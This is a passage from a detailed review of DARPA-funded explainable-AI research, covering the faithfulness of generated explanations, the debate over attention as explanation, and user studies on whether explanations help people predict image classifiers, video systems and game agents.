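For generator A, using natural logarithms, the traffic light adds 0.7 × log(0.7/0.6), or 0.108. The car ahead subtracts 0.081, and the trees add nothing because their weights are equal. Generator B gives the light very little weight, so the light adds 1.362, while the trees subtract only 0.195. B's penalty is over 40 times as large as A's, so training pushes B towards a map like A's.

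The penalty compares the two maps and has no effect on what the generator writes about the regions it weights. Suppose the controller had learned to brake for the metal gantry that holds up the traffic light, regardless of the light's color. The gantry and the light could fall in the same region, the maps could match perfectly, and the generator could still write "because the light is red". Since all three versions also receive the controller's commands, each can write a reason that fits the action.

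### How people rated the reasons

The researchers picked 250 video clips at random and had three people judge each reason. They counted a reason as correct if at least two of the three said it was. They also scored the reasons automatically with CIDEr-D, which counts the phrases a sentence shares with one written by a person and gives more credit for unusual phrases.

| Version | Reasons that judges rated correct | Similarity to human reasons (CIDEr-D) |
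|---|---|---|
| Weak alignment | 66.0% (165 of 250) | 69.5 |
| Rationalization | 64.0% (160 of 250) | 62.0 |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% (156 of 250) | 66.1 |

The weakly aligned version beat the rationalization by five clips. That difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard even if the judges had agreed about the two versions on every other clip. The strongly aligned version, which has the closest tie to the controller, came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller gives weight to places where a stop sign might appear, which may confuse the generator when no sign is there. If so, the judges may have marked this version down for reflecting the controller too closely.

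The judges could not check a reason against the controller. They could only decide whether it fit what they saw on the road, which a good rationalization is designed to do. In one clip, the controller gave weight to a vehicle in front. The reason given in the aligned versions was that the car ahead was moving slowly, while the reason in the rationalization was that the car was turning right. That clip suggests that alignment can make a difference, but correctness ratings cannot show how often it does.

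The automatic scores show a clearer advantage for alignment, but the comparison changes two things at once. The researchers trained the controller to concentrate its weight on fewer regions for the two aligned versions but not for the rationalization. Without that extra training, weak alignment scored 64.2 and strong alignment 62.2, compared with 62.0 for the rationalization. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the generator a sparser map to match. The sparser map also reduced driving accuracy somewhat, as DARPA had expected of explainable models. The average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 meters per second squared, and to 5.02 when the researchers pushed sparseness further.

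### Whose reasons the generator learned

The researchers collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset to train the generator to give reasons. It has 6,984 videos of people driving, totaling 77 hours and more than 26,000 actions. Mechanical Turk workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. They described what the driver was doing and, in a separate box, explained why.

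None of these workers had driven the cars, so they inferred each reason from the video. If a driver braked because a passenger asked to stop, but the worker saw a red light, the worker would record the light as the reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons they treated as correct were rationalizations, and that nobody can obtain a human account of what the controller was "thinking". The generator therefore learned to explain a neural network from observers' guesses about human drivers.

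The observers agreed with each other to some extent. On 165 clips where two workers had described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 201 for similarity. But a reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 137, about two-thirds as much. People give much the same reasons for stopping from one video to the next, and "light" and "red" are among the most common words in the dataset's explanations. A generator that receives the command to brake can therefore come fairly close to a human explanation by giving a stock reason.

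Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the answer. Such an argument is independent of the model: a red light is a sound argument for stopping whether or not it affected the controller. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), concluded more generally that a text generator trained on human explanations will mainly produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful. They warned that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

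### Keeping only the reasons that fit the model

One remedy is to discard the human reasons that do not match what the model did. Wu and Mooney (2018) tried this in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* at the University of Texas at Austin, also with XAI funding. Their system answers questions about pictures. If asked what sport a picture shows, it might answer "surfing" and add that the man is riding a wave on a surfboard.

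The system first divides the picture into as many as 80 objects. Wu and Mooney measured how much each object mattered to an answer using Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, which measure how much the answer's score would change if an object's features changed slightly. They also used Grad-CAM to measure how much each object contributed to the probability that their generator would write a given human explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists of numbers, one for the answer and one for the explanation. It is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

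Suppose the answer "surfing" depends on the surfer, the board and the wave with strengths of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. An explanation with strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would score 0.98. One mostly about the wave, with strengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, would score 0.24. Wu and Mooney set the threshold at 0.3, so the generator would learn from the first explanation but not the second, even if a person had written both and both described the picture accurately.

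By the end of training, about 30 percent of the human explanations could not be traced to the objects behind the model's answer. Wu and Mooney could not tell whether those explanations gave reasons the model had not used or the generator had failed to connect the words to the right objects. They also discarded explanations for questions the model had answered wrongly, which left about 15,000 of the original 29,000.

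Filtering raised the average faithfulness score to 0.45, from 0.38 for a generator trained on 15,000 explanations chosen at random. Rewarding the generator directly for matching the gradients raised it to 0.56. This test is partly circular because the same score had selected the training sentences, so Wu and Mooney also used LIME, which hides objects at random to see which ones affect the answer. When LIME was set to select two objects per answer, the match between those objects and the ones in the explanations rose from 0.60 to 0.65 with filtering, and to 0.71 with the extra reward. The sentences also came to resemble human ones slightly more, so greater faithfulness did not make them less natural.

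An earlier attempt to improve on the bird system, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), used a different filter. As Wu and Mooney describe it, Hendricks and colleagues generated several sentences for each picture and rejected those they could not match to something in the image. This would catch the red belly on the cliff swallow, but not a true remark about a white breast that had played no part in the classifier's decision, the kind of error Wu and Mooney wanted to remove.

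Their own check covers only part of each sentence, because the system could link an average of 1.6 words per explanation to an object in the picture. If the explanation is that a man is riding a wave, the score can show that the man and the wave mattered, but not that the model used the fact that he was riding it. The LIME test and the human ratings also included only questions the model answered correctly. An analyst most needs a faithful explanation when the answer is wrong, and these results don't show how the generator would perform then.

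### Whether attention shows what mattered

Wu and Mooney's filter used gradients, while the Berkeley system used attention. In a later revision of their paper, Wu and Mooney cited evidence that gradients are more faithful than attention. Some of that evidence came from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which set off a dispute among researchers working on language.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and found that neither was consistently true. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the network had put most of its attention on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace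 found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same output. A user who saw the original weights would conclude that the network had recognized a complaint, but would have no idea what it was doing if shown the other set.

They attributed the problem to how these networks process text. By the time a recurrent network computes its attention, its stored representation of each word may contain information from the whole text, so a high weight on "waste" may partly reflect other words. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, attention agreed with gradients much better, at about 0.65 on the same reviews.

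Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed parts of the input at the attention layer itself. In a network that classified documents by weighting their sentences, they deleted the sentence with the most attention and checked whether the decision changed. On all four datasets, it stayed the same in more than 84 percent of cases, likely because documents are redundant. A question about sports, for example, may have several sentences that each reveal the subject. But when Serrano and Smith deleted items one by one until the decision changed, ranking the items by gradient often required fewer deletions than ranking them by attention. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

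Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace found their alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parts of the network that compute them, then either shuffled the weights at random or searched automatically for different ones, one text at a time. No actual network had produced the map that emphasized "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

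Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a fairer test by training complete networks to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. They succeeded, though the new attention maps differed less from the original than those Jain and Wallace had found by search. They then gave each set of weights to a much simpler model that looked at words one by one. On movie reviews, this model reached an accuracy score (F1) of 0.91 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights for every word, and 0.70 with the alternative weights. The original attention had therefore captured something real about which words matter. Even so, they accepted that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to be the one true explanation of a network's decision.

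Later work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which attention agreed with other measures when a network compared two texts but was not faithful when the network classified a single text. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a similar divide. Its method produced alternative maps that worked for classification, but failed to produce them for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

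None of these researchers tested driving systems. The Berkeley controller's convolutional layers mix information only from neighboring parts of the picture, so its attention map may be more reliable than a recurrent network's. But the penalty makes the generator's sentences only as faithful as that map. If two controllers can drive equally well with different maps, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks could classify equally well with different maps, the penalty would train the generator to give different reasons for the same driving.

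Two of the Berkeley researchers, Kim and Canny, had already tested the map of an earlier driving network in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017). They grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn and measured whether the steering changed. On two sets of driving videos, 62 and 58 percent of the blobs were spurious, meaning that hiding them had no real effect. For instance, the network would highlight trees and bushes where road signs often stand. Hiding one blob at a time may exaggerate the problem, for the reason Serrano and Smith gave. If a car ahead has two brake lights, hiding either one might change nothing even though the network depends on them. Faint blobs also count the same as bright ones in these figures.

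Kim and Canny removed the spurious blobs from the attention map before showing it to users. The 2018 system did not include this step, and Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a region it highlights may therefore have no effect on the controller. They left the problem for future work. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes another driving network, whose sparser maps concentrate on a few plausible areas but in some cases still fail to capture what caused the car's behavior.

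Researchers could also apply Kim and Canny's test to the sentences. When the system wrote that the car was stopping because the light was red, they could black out the light and see whether the controller still braked. Kim and colleagues did not report such a test, so their results don't show how many of the reasons that judges rated correct were the actual causes of the controller's actions.

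## Experiments on image and video analysis (2018–2021)

Kim and colleagues asked judges whether an explanation fit the situation on the road, but not whether it helped anyone predict what the car would do. The program's teams working on explanations for analysts studied that kind of question by showing people pictures or videos with an AI system's explanations and asking them to predict the system's behavior or decide whether to accept its answers.

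Many of these experiments used visual question answering, the task Wu and Mooney's system performed, with questions such as "What color is the umbrella?" The task somewhat resembles searching surveillance images, and people can check the answers without training.

### Fifty examples or an explanation

The least encouraging result came from an early study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), which had several funders, including DARPA. It tested 280 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom saw 100 pictures, all with the same question. Some predicted whether a visual question answering (VQA) system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from a vocabulary of 1,000. The first 50 pictures were for practice, and some workers learned after each guess what the system had done. Everyone then made predictions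 for the other 50 without feedback.

| | Predicting success or failure | Predicting the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3% (always guess "correct") | 31.4% (the system's usual answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback on 50 pictures | 75.8% | 51.1% |

With feedback, workers noticed patterns in the system's answers. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed. When asked the time, it answered with something like "daytime" instead of a clock time, and it was bad at counting more than a few people. Workers who had noticed these patterns could apply them to new pictures.

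Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers; attention maps over the picture and the question; and Grad-CAM maps of the picture. None made a statistically significant difference to either task, whether people saw them with feedback, without it, or only during practice.

The Grad-CAM maps did contain some information about failures. A small neural network given the question and the map predicted failures with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for one given the question and ordinary image features. But those networks had trained on two-thirds of a large dataset, and a person looking at a few dozen colored maps may be unable to find the same patterns. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

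The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because its 280 workers were spread over at least ten combinations of task, feedback and display, an average of at most 28 people per group. The large benefit of feedback also depended on the design. Someone who has seen 50 answers to "Is it raining?" is well prepared for the next 50, but an analyst who asks a new question each time would learn much less from experience.

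### Better predictions when the system was wrong

The program's team at SRI International got a more favorable result with varied questions. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) divided 90 people into six groups of 15. In each trial, people saw a picture and a question and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Everyone then saw the right answer and the system's top five answers.

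The control group had no explanations. A second group saw attention maps, and a third could also redraw the map and see whether the answer changed. A fourth saw outlines of the objects that had received attention. The fifth saw labeled boxes, a diagram of how the objects were related, and a sentence, while the sixth saw everything. To write the sentence, the program chose descriptions that people had already written for the parts of the picture with the most attention. An analyst's new images would have no such descriptions, and the boxes and diagrams also relied on human labels.

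Across 10,513 trials, people with explanations made more accurate predictions than the control group. The difference was significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). This pattern later became one of the program's general lessons, although 0.061 is only just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values probably also overstate the evidence, because the test compared numbers of correct predictions and apparently treated every trial as independent, even though each person contributed over 100 trials on average.

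The explanations slowed participants down, partly because participants also had to rate them. In up to an hour, members of the control group completed about 275 trials each, while those who saw every explanation completed only about 56. The control group therefore got nearly five times as much feedback, which makes the advantage of the explanation groups more impressive. But an analyst with a backlog of images might prefer to check five times as many without explanations.

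The group that saw all the explanations predicted no better than the others, and in interviews its members complained of too much information and conflicting explanations. People who could redraw the attention map were more confident than the other groups, but their predictions were less accurate on average.

When people rated an explanation helpful, their predictions were more accurate if the system was right, but the explanation misled them if the system was wrong. A map that neatly covered the relevant object probably made them expect a correct answer even when the system was wrong.

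### Why the two results differ

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. In the Georgia Tech experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, feedback on a single repeated question taught people most of what they could easily learn, so explanations could add little. The SRI team used nearly 4,000 different pairs of pictures and questions and left out yes-or-no and counting questions, where a model's habits, such as always answering "no", are easiest to spot. An explanation of each case was more useful there because earlier cases were a poorer guide.

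The explanations differed too. SRI's included objects, relations and sentences as well as maps. Its participants sat through a long session and an interview instead of working alone for a small fee. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also reported a single average over the system's successes and failures, which might hardly change if explanations helped people with one and hurt them with the other.

General suspicion could produce that pattern. A strange-looking map may remind people that the system makes mistakes, so they predict failure more often without knowing any better where the failures are. Suppose a system correctly answers 45 of 50 easy questions, 8 of 20 doubtful ones and 7 of 30 hard ones, for a total of 60 out of 100, and the user can tell which questions are which.

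| Where the user expects failure | Right answers predicted | Wrong answers predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions only | 53 of 60 | 23 of 40 | 76 |
| Doubtful and hard questions | 45 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 80 |

A user who moves from the first policy to the second catches 12 more errors and makes more correct predictions overall, without learning anything new about any question. Suspicion could therefore explain even an overall improvement like SRI's. Researchers can detect it by checking whether users' predictions get worse where the system is right. The SRI team did not test for suspicion separately, but its participants' ratings show that they responded differently to different explanations, so suspicion is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

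SRI's other experiments give some further support to explanations. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) examined how well people could judge which kinds of task a system does well, which is closer to the test operator's question. People saw 25 sets of four questions, one each about an action, an attribute, an object and a count, and after each set they ranked the four by how well the system seemed to handle them. For an older system, the final correlation between these rankings and the system's real accuracy was 0.76 without attention maps and 0.81 with them, which was not a significant difference. For a newer system, it was 0.61 without the maps and 0.92 with them.

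With four items to rank, swapping two adjacent items gives a correlation of 0.8, so people who saw the newer system's maps came very close to the true order. But each group had only ten people, and the newer system's control group did worse than the older system's, so some of the large improvement may be due to who happened to be in that control group.

*Can You Explain That?* (2019) describes a game in which players questioned a system to work out which picture to choose. Without explanations, they blindly trusted its wrong answers. Correct explanations helped most when the answers were unreliable, because players asked follow-up questions, while incorrect explanations made them play worse. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) presents maps that mark the parts of a picture likely to cause an error. Users rated these more helpful than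 attention maps alone, but such ratings are weak evidence because they had misled people in the larger SRI study.

### Rules, birds and aircraft

The Raytheon BBN team, which included Devi Parikh, who also worked on the Georgia Tech experiment, came to a similar view of fixed displays. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the project, reported that simple explanations helped people judge a system's general competence but only slightly affected their predictions for particular examples.

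At the suggestion of Gary Klein of the IHMC team, researchers tried explaining the whole system instead of individual answers. They studied a question-answering system's record and wrote down its strengths and weaknesses by hand. The system is almost always right when the answer is a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong when the question requires reading letters or numbers. It usually gets "how many" questions right when the answer is 2, sometimes when it is 1, and rarely otherwise. For anything else, users should rely on their own judgment, knowing that the system is right slightly more often than not.

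About 200 Mechanical Turk workers saw these rules while predicting when the system would succeed or fail, and about 200 others made the same predictions without them. Workers who saw the rules were correct 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that the rules were written by people who had explored the whole dataset. Both groups learned after each prediction whether it was correct, so some of the control group may have worked out parts of the rules themselves.

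The team had more success when it used explanations to teach people about the world, as in a test where people learned to tell similar bird species apart. If a learner chose the wrong species, the program took a picture of that species and found a small region, such as part of the head, that would make the classifier choose it too if pasted into the original picture. Learners then identified new birds from memory. They got 78.8 percent right after this training, compared with 74.3 percent after training with Grad-CAM maps and 71.1 percent with no explanation. This method is useful for training analysts to recognize vehicles, but learning to tell two vehicles apart doesn't necessarily teach an analyst when the classifier will confuse them.

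Ferguson and colleagues also tested whether people could correct a system. A detector had to find a new class of object, such as a type of aircraft, after seeing a single example. Crowdworkers chose which of five features the detector should count most strongly against a match. They picked a feature that improved the detector 38 percent of the time, nearly twice the 20 percent expected from guessing. But their wrong choices did enough damage that the average gain was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting a system takes more understanding than predicting what it will do, and a mistaken correction can affect every later image.

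### When the explanation is wrong

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave some users false explanations in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, whereas the experiments above used whatever explanations the system produced. The study was part of the XAI program, which funded it through a contract with researchers at the University of Florida and the University of Texas at Dallas.

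One system answers questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut an orange on a plate. A neural network first labels the actions, objects and locations in each frame. A second model, built from probabilities that people can interpret more easily, corrects these labels based on which ones usually occur together or follow one another, then answers the question. The display marks the relevant parts of the video, lists the three most likely combinations, such as "cut, orange, plate", and shows a score for each item.

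The researchers recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 for each of four conditions. The first group had only the videos. The second also saw the system's answers, and the third saw the answers with explanations. The fourth saw the same answers with explanations taken from other questions, which the researchers had checked to ensure none was helpful by accident. The first and fourth groups were additions to the evaluators' template, which had no group working without AI and no dummy explanation. Each person answered 20 yes-or-no questions, and the system was right on 16 of them.

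People given genuine explanations made significantly fewer errors than any other group and were faster than people given answers alone or only the video. People given answers alone did not do significantly better than people with no AI. People given mismatched explanations made more errors than either of those groups.

The mismatched explanations led to under-reliance. People who saw no explanations agreed with the system about 80 percent of the time, which matched its accuracy. Those with genuine explanations agreed more often and those with mismatched ones less often, even though the system's answers were identical. People with mismatched explanations worked quickly and apparently rejected many correct answers because the explanations made no sense.

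The genuine explanations may have helped mainly as a search tool. They showed users which part of a video to watch, so users could check the answer without understanding how the system had reached it. When the researchers later asked people to predict the system's answers to new questions, those who had seen explanations did no better than those who had not. Explanations that lead straight to the evidence would help an analyst, but a test operator would have learned little from them about when the system fails. With only four wrong answers per person, users had little chance to learn about failures.

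The false explanations were also easy to recognize. A user who asks about an orange and sees a segment about washing a carrot knows something has gone wrong. The bird system's mention of a red belly on a cliff swallow was a different kind of false explanation, written to support its answer. Nourani and colleagues did not test explanations of that kind, which seem more likely to cause over-reliance.

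*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) describes an experiment with news articles in which explanations did not significantly increase users' agreement with the system. One group came to trust the system less, with good reason, because a heat map over the words showed that it judged articles only by keywords.

The order in which users see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2021) describes a second experiment by the Dallas and Florida researchers, in which 110 people used the video system to check whether cooks had followed a list of kitchen rules. Some started with rules that the system handled well, and others with rules it handled badly. Those who saw its strengths first made more errors, apparently because they kept relying on it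 when it began to fail. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it did well. This happened with or without explanations, so a few early cases can leave an impression that later explanations do not correct.

### Examples chosen to teach

Rutgers instead used a method called Bayesian teaching, which treats explanation as a teacher's choice of examples. The teacher has a model of how the learner reasons and picks the examples most likely to lead the learner to a particular conclusion, in this case the AI's answer.

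In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian Teaching to an image classifier. If the classifier labels a picture of a barn with a weathervane as a flagpole, for example, the program chooses two pictures of flagpoles and two of barns to explain that label.

It first draws 1,000 random pairs of flagpole pictures and 1,000 random pairs of barn pictures from the training data, which can be combined into a million sets of four. A second model then stands in for the user. For each set, it calculates how well the original picture fits with the two flagpoles, *F*, and with the two barns, *B*. The probability that this simulated user would answer "flagpole" is

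P(flagpole | examples) = F / (F + B).

If *F* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.1, the probability is 0.86. If the program swaps in two barns that look more like the original, *B* might rise to 0.5, which would lower the probability to 0.55. In full Bayesian teaching, each set's chance of being chosen is proportional to this probability if no set is favored in advance. In their experiment, Yang and colleagues counted a set as helpful if the probability was above 0.8, so only the first set would qualify.

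They used the same idea to make saliency maps, with pixels in place of pictures. The program covers parts of the picture with each of 1,000 random masks in turn and records the classifier's confidence in its original answer. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that preserved the answer. In this example, the map would show that the weathervane mattered more than the barn.

The simulated user is almost the same network as the classifier, so the method assumes that people see similarities between pictures much as the network does. It also chooses examples for their effect on the learner, regardless of how much they influenced the classifier's training. The examples could therefore help someone predict the classifier's answer without accurately showing where that answer came from.

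In the experiment, 631 Mechanical Turk workers predicted, without feedback, which of two labels the classifier would give to each of 150 pictures. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was wrong on 100 of them. Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label the pictures as they would, a tendency that Yang and colleagues call belief projection. The table shows how often people expected the classifier to choose the true label.

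| Group | When it was right | When it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 67.5% | 17.8 points |
| Maps and helpful examples | 78.9% | 56.0% | 22.9 points |

This comparison tests whether explanations make people more suspicious in general, which the SRI study did not test. With explanations, people caught 44.0 percent of the classifier's errors instead of 32.5 percent, but they also predicted fewer of its correct answers, so they had become more suspicious in general. Their suspicion was also slightly more accurate, since the gain on errors was about 5 percentage points larger than the loss on correct answers.

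Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the system fails. In the experiment, participants' overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.0 percent because two-thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 80 percent of the time, their accuracy would fall from about 75 to 72 percent. The explanations would improve accuracy only if the classifier was right less than about 64 percent of the time, though they could still be useful above that level if catching an error mattered more than recognizing a correct answer.

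Yang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of explanation. Saliency maps reduced the odds that people would expect a correct answer by about 35 percent when the classifier was wrong, and by about 43 percent when it was right. By this measure, the maps alone made people more suspicious without helping them tell when the classifier was wrong. Compared with random examples, helpful examples improved people's predictions when the classifier was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. They were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as similar breeds of dog, where people needed to learn what the labels meant.

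### The study with radiologists

The Rutgers team then tested its method with medical experts. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used an AI system that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Turek presented the work, a collaboration with GE Healthcare, as relevant to the military because pneumothorax is a common battlefield injury. It was also one of the few studies in the program whose users were professionally trained in the task.

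The system gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a collapsed lung and bases its diagnosis on how many pixels have high probabilities. The simulated user applies the same kind of rule but must learn its thresholds from four X-rays. For each explanation, the program tried 10,000 random sets of four and kept those that led the simulated user to the system's diagnosis with near certainty. Each set had to include a correct diagnosis of pneumothorax, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a missed case.

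Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. They first diagnosed an X-ray themselves, then studied the four examples and a saliency map of the original X-ray, and then predicted the system's diagnosis. On average, they predicted 6 of 8 correctly. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of cases that the system diagnosed correctly and incorrectly, so a doctor who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the system would agree would have scored 4.

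The saliency map showed the probabilities from which the system made its diagnosis. A large bright patch meant that the system had probably found a collapsed lung, so participants could almost read the system's diagnosis off the map. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the examples or the map improved participants' predictions.

In the second part, participants saw the system's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify it for use on similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Folke and colleagues took this as a sign of appropriate trust. But adding examples to the saliency maps made no reliable difference, and participants mostly certified the system when they agreed with its diagnosis. They gave that agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. They may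 have been relying on their own reading of the X-ray, which would have helped them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones even without an explanation.

Some comments showed participants using the explanations. In a few cases, they refused to certify a correct diagnosis because the system had looked in the wrong place, or because it seemed unreliable for patients who had previously had lung surgery. An operator deciding where to use a system would need to make such judgments. But the system was right about 90 percent of the time in ordinary use, compared with half the time in the experiment. If participants certified at the same rates in ordinary use, they would make the right decision in about 71 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent if they certified everything.

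## Experiments with game agents, robots and drones (2018–2021)

The radiologists in the Rutgers study decided whether to certify a system for further use, much as DARPA's test operator must do with a drone. The operator's decision is harder in one respect, because a drone makes a long series of choices and each one changes the situation for the next. The program's autonomy teams studied this problem mainly in video games and simulators, where failures do no damage and researchers can show everyone the same decisions. The software that chooses the actions is called an agent.

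### An agent that had memorized its moves

Charles River Analytics began with Amidar, a 1980s video game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid, scoring points the first time they cross each line segment, and has to avoid five enemies. The team trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward from each possible move, and the agent made the move with the highest estimate. The agent seemed to play cleverly, for example by heading towards an enemy and turning into a side path at the last moment.

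The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, which are statements about what the agent would have done if something had been different. An explanation might be that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have gone straight if the enemy had not been there. Researchers can check this by removing the enemy and running the game again. But the agent did not respond consistently to such changes, as Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recount in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. After a lot of debugging, the team began to suspect that the problem was in the agent, not the explanation software.

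Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an Amidar agent's score fell by about a factor of ten when they filled in one line segment before the game started. The change left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent had never started from such a board in training. Removing an enemy also lowered the score, though it should have made the game easier. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the agent had been using the enemies' positions as a signal for its next move.

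The natural explanation, that the agent turned to avoid an enemy, would therefore have been false. A faithful explanation would be that the agent had learned to make this move in this situation, but an operator could infer nothing from that about any other situation. Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because it is in the script, and who would have no idea what to do in a scene that isn't.

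Better training made agents somewhat more robust. In CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the team varied the starting position much more in testing than in training. A Q-network kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 82 percent of tests, while an agent trained with a different algorithm, PPO, did so in 92 percent. Making a fragile agent more robust might help an operator more than explaining it better.

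In the meantime, the team built a display to warn users when the Amidar agent was out of its depth. One of its measures was the distance from the current game state *s* to the most similar state *s\** in the training data:

D(s) = min ‖F(s\*) − F(s)‖².

*F*(*s*) is the list of numbers the network's second-to-last layer computes for a state. The display plotted this distance against the error in the agent's estimate of its future reward and added a written interpretation. It also showed how well the agent would have scored if someone had moved the player, added a line segment or filled one in.

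Both measures have weaknesses. If the network's numbers hardly change when someone fills in a segment, the distance will be small even if the agent is about to fail. The team could calculate the error only after playing each game to the end, so an operator could not have used it during a mission.

Eighteen people watched three versions of the agent, some with this display and some with only the game video. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.32 with the display and 2.60 without it. The abstract reports a statistically significant increase in trust, but the paper's test gives p = 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. That figure matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. "User acceptance" was significantly higher with the display, at 4.02 compared with 2.67, but those questions asked whether the interface would help people understand how the agent performs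 in different conditions, so a display with explanations would be expected to score higher than a plain video.

The display did not significantly improve people's predictions of how well the agents would do. The company had a similar result with 22 people and a system that classified pedestrians. Explanations raised their trust and acceptance but did not make their predictions more accurate. Higher trust without better predictions is a bad outcome when an agent is as fragile as the Amidar player.

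### Showing the rewards an agent expects

The team at Oregon State University designed its agent so that there would be something to explain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game in which a tank sits in the middle of four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. The tank gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged.

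An ordinary Q-network would give one number for each possible attack. This agent had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or the destruction of friendly towns, and added up their estimates:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and *c* is the type of reward. Suppose that only three types matter for a certain decision.

| Expected future points | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort |
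|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | 90 | 40 |
| Destroying enemy forts | 60 | 100 |
| Damage to friendly towns | −20 | −50 |
| Total | 130 | 90 |

The agent attacks the big fort. When the points it expects are shown as bars, a user can see that it expects more points for destruction from attacking the small one. The bars accurately reflect how the agent chooses, since it adds up these same numbers, but they do not explain where each number comes from. To show this, the researchers made saliency maps. They changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and highlighted the changes that affected a bar most.

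The study had 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw the saliency maps, the reward bars, or both. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions, then saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of basic concepts, with small additions for subtler points and deductions for errors.

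Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw none (p = 0.005). The reward bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who did not was significant (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for the maps was not (p = 0.086).

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for attacking its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves to explore the game, and some of these hit its friends. The researchers turned off the random moves after training, but the agent's estimates still included the resulting penalties. The evidence that the maps gave people a special insight is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved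 differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

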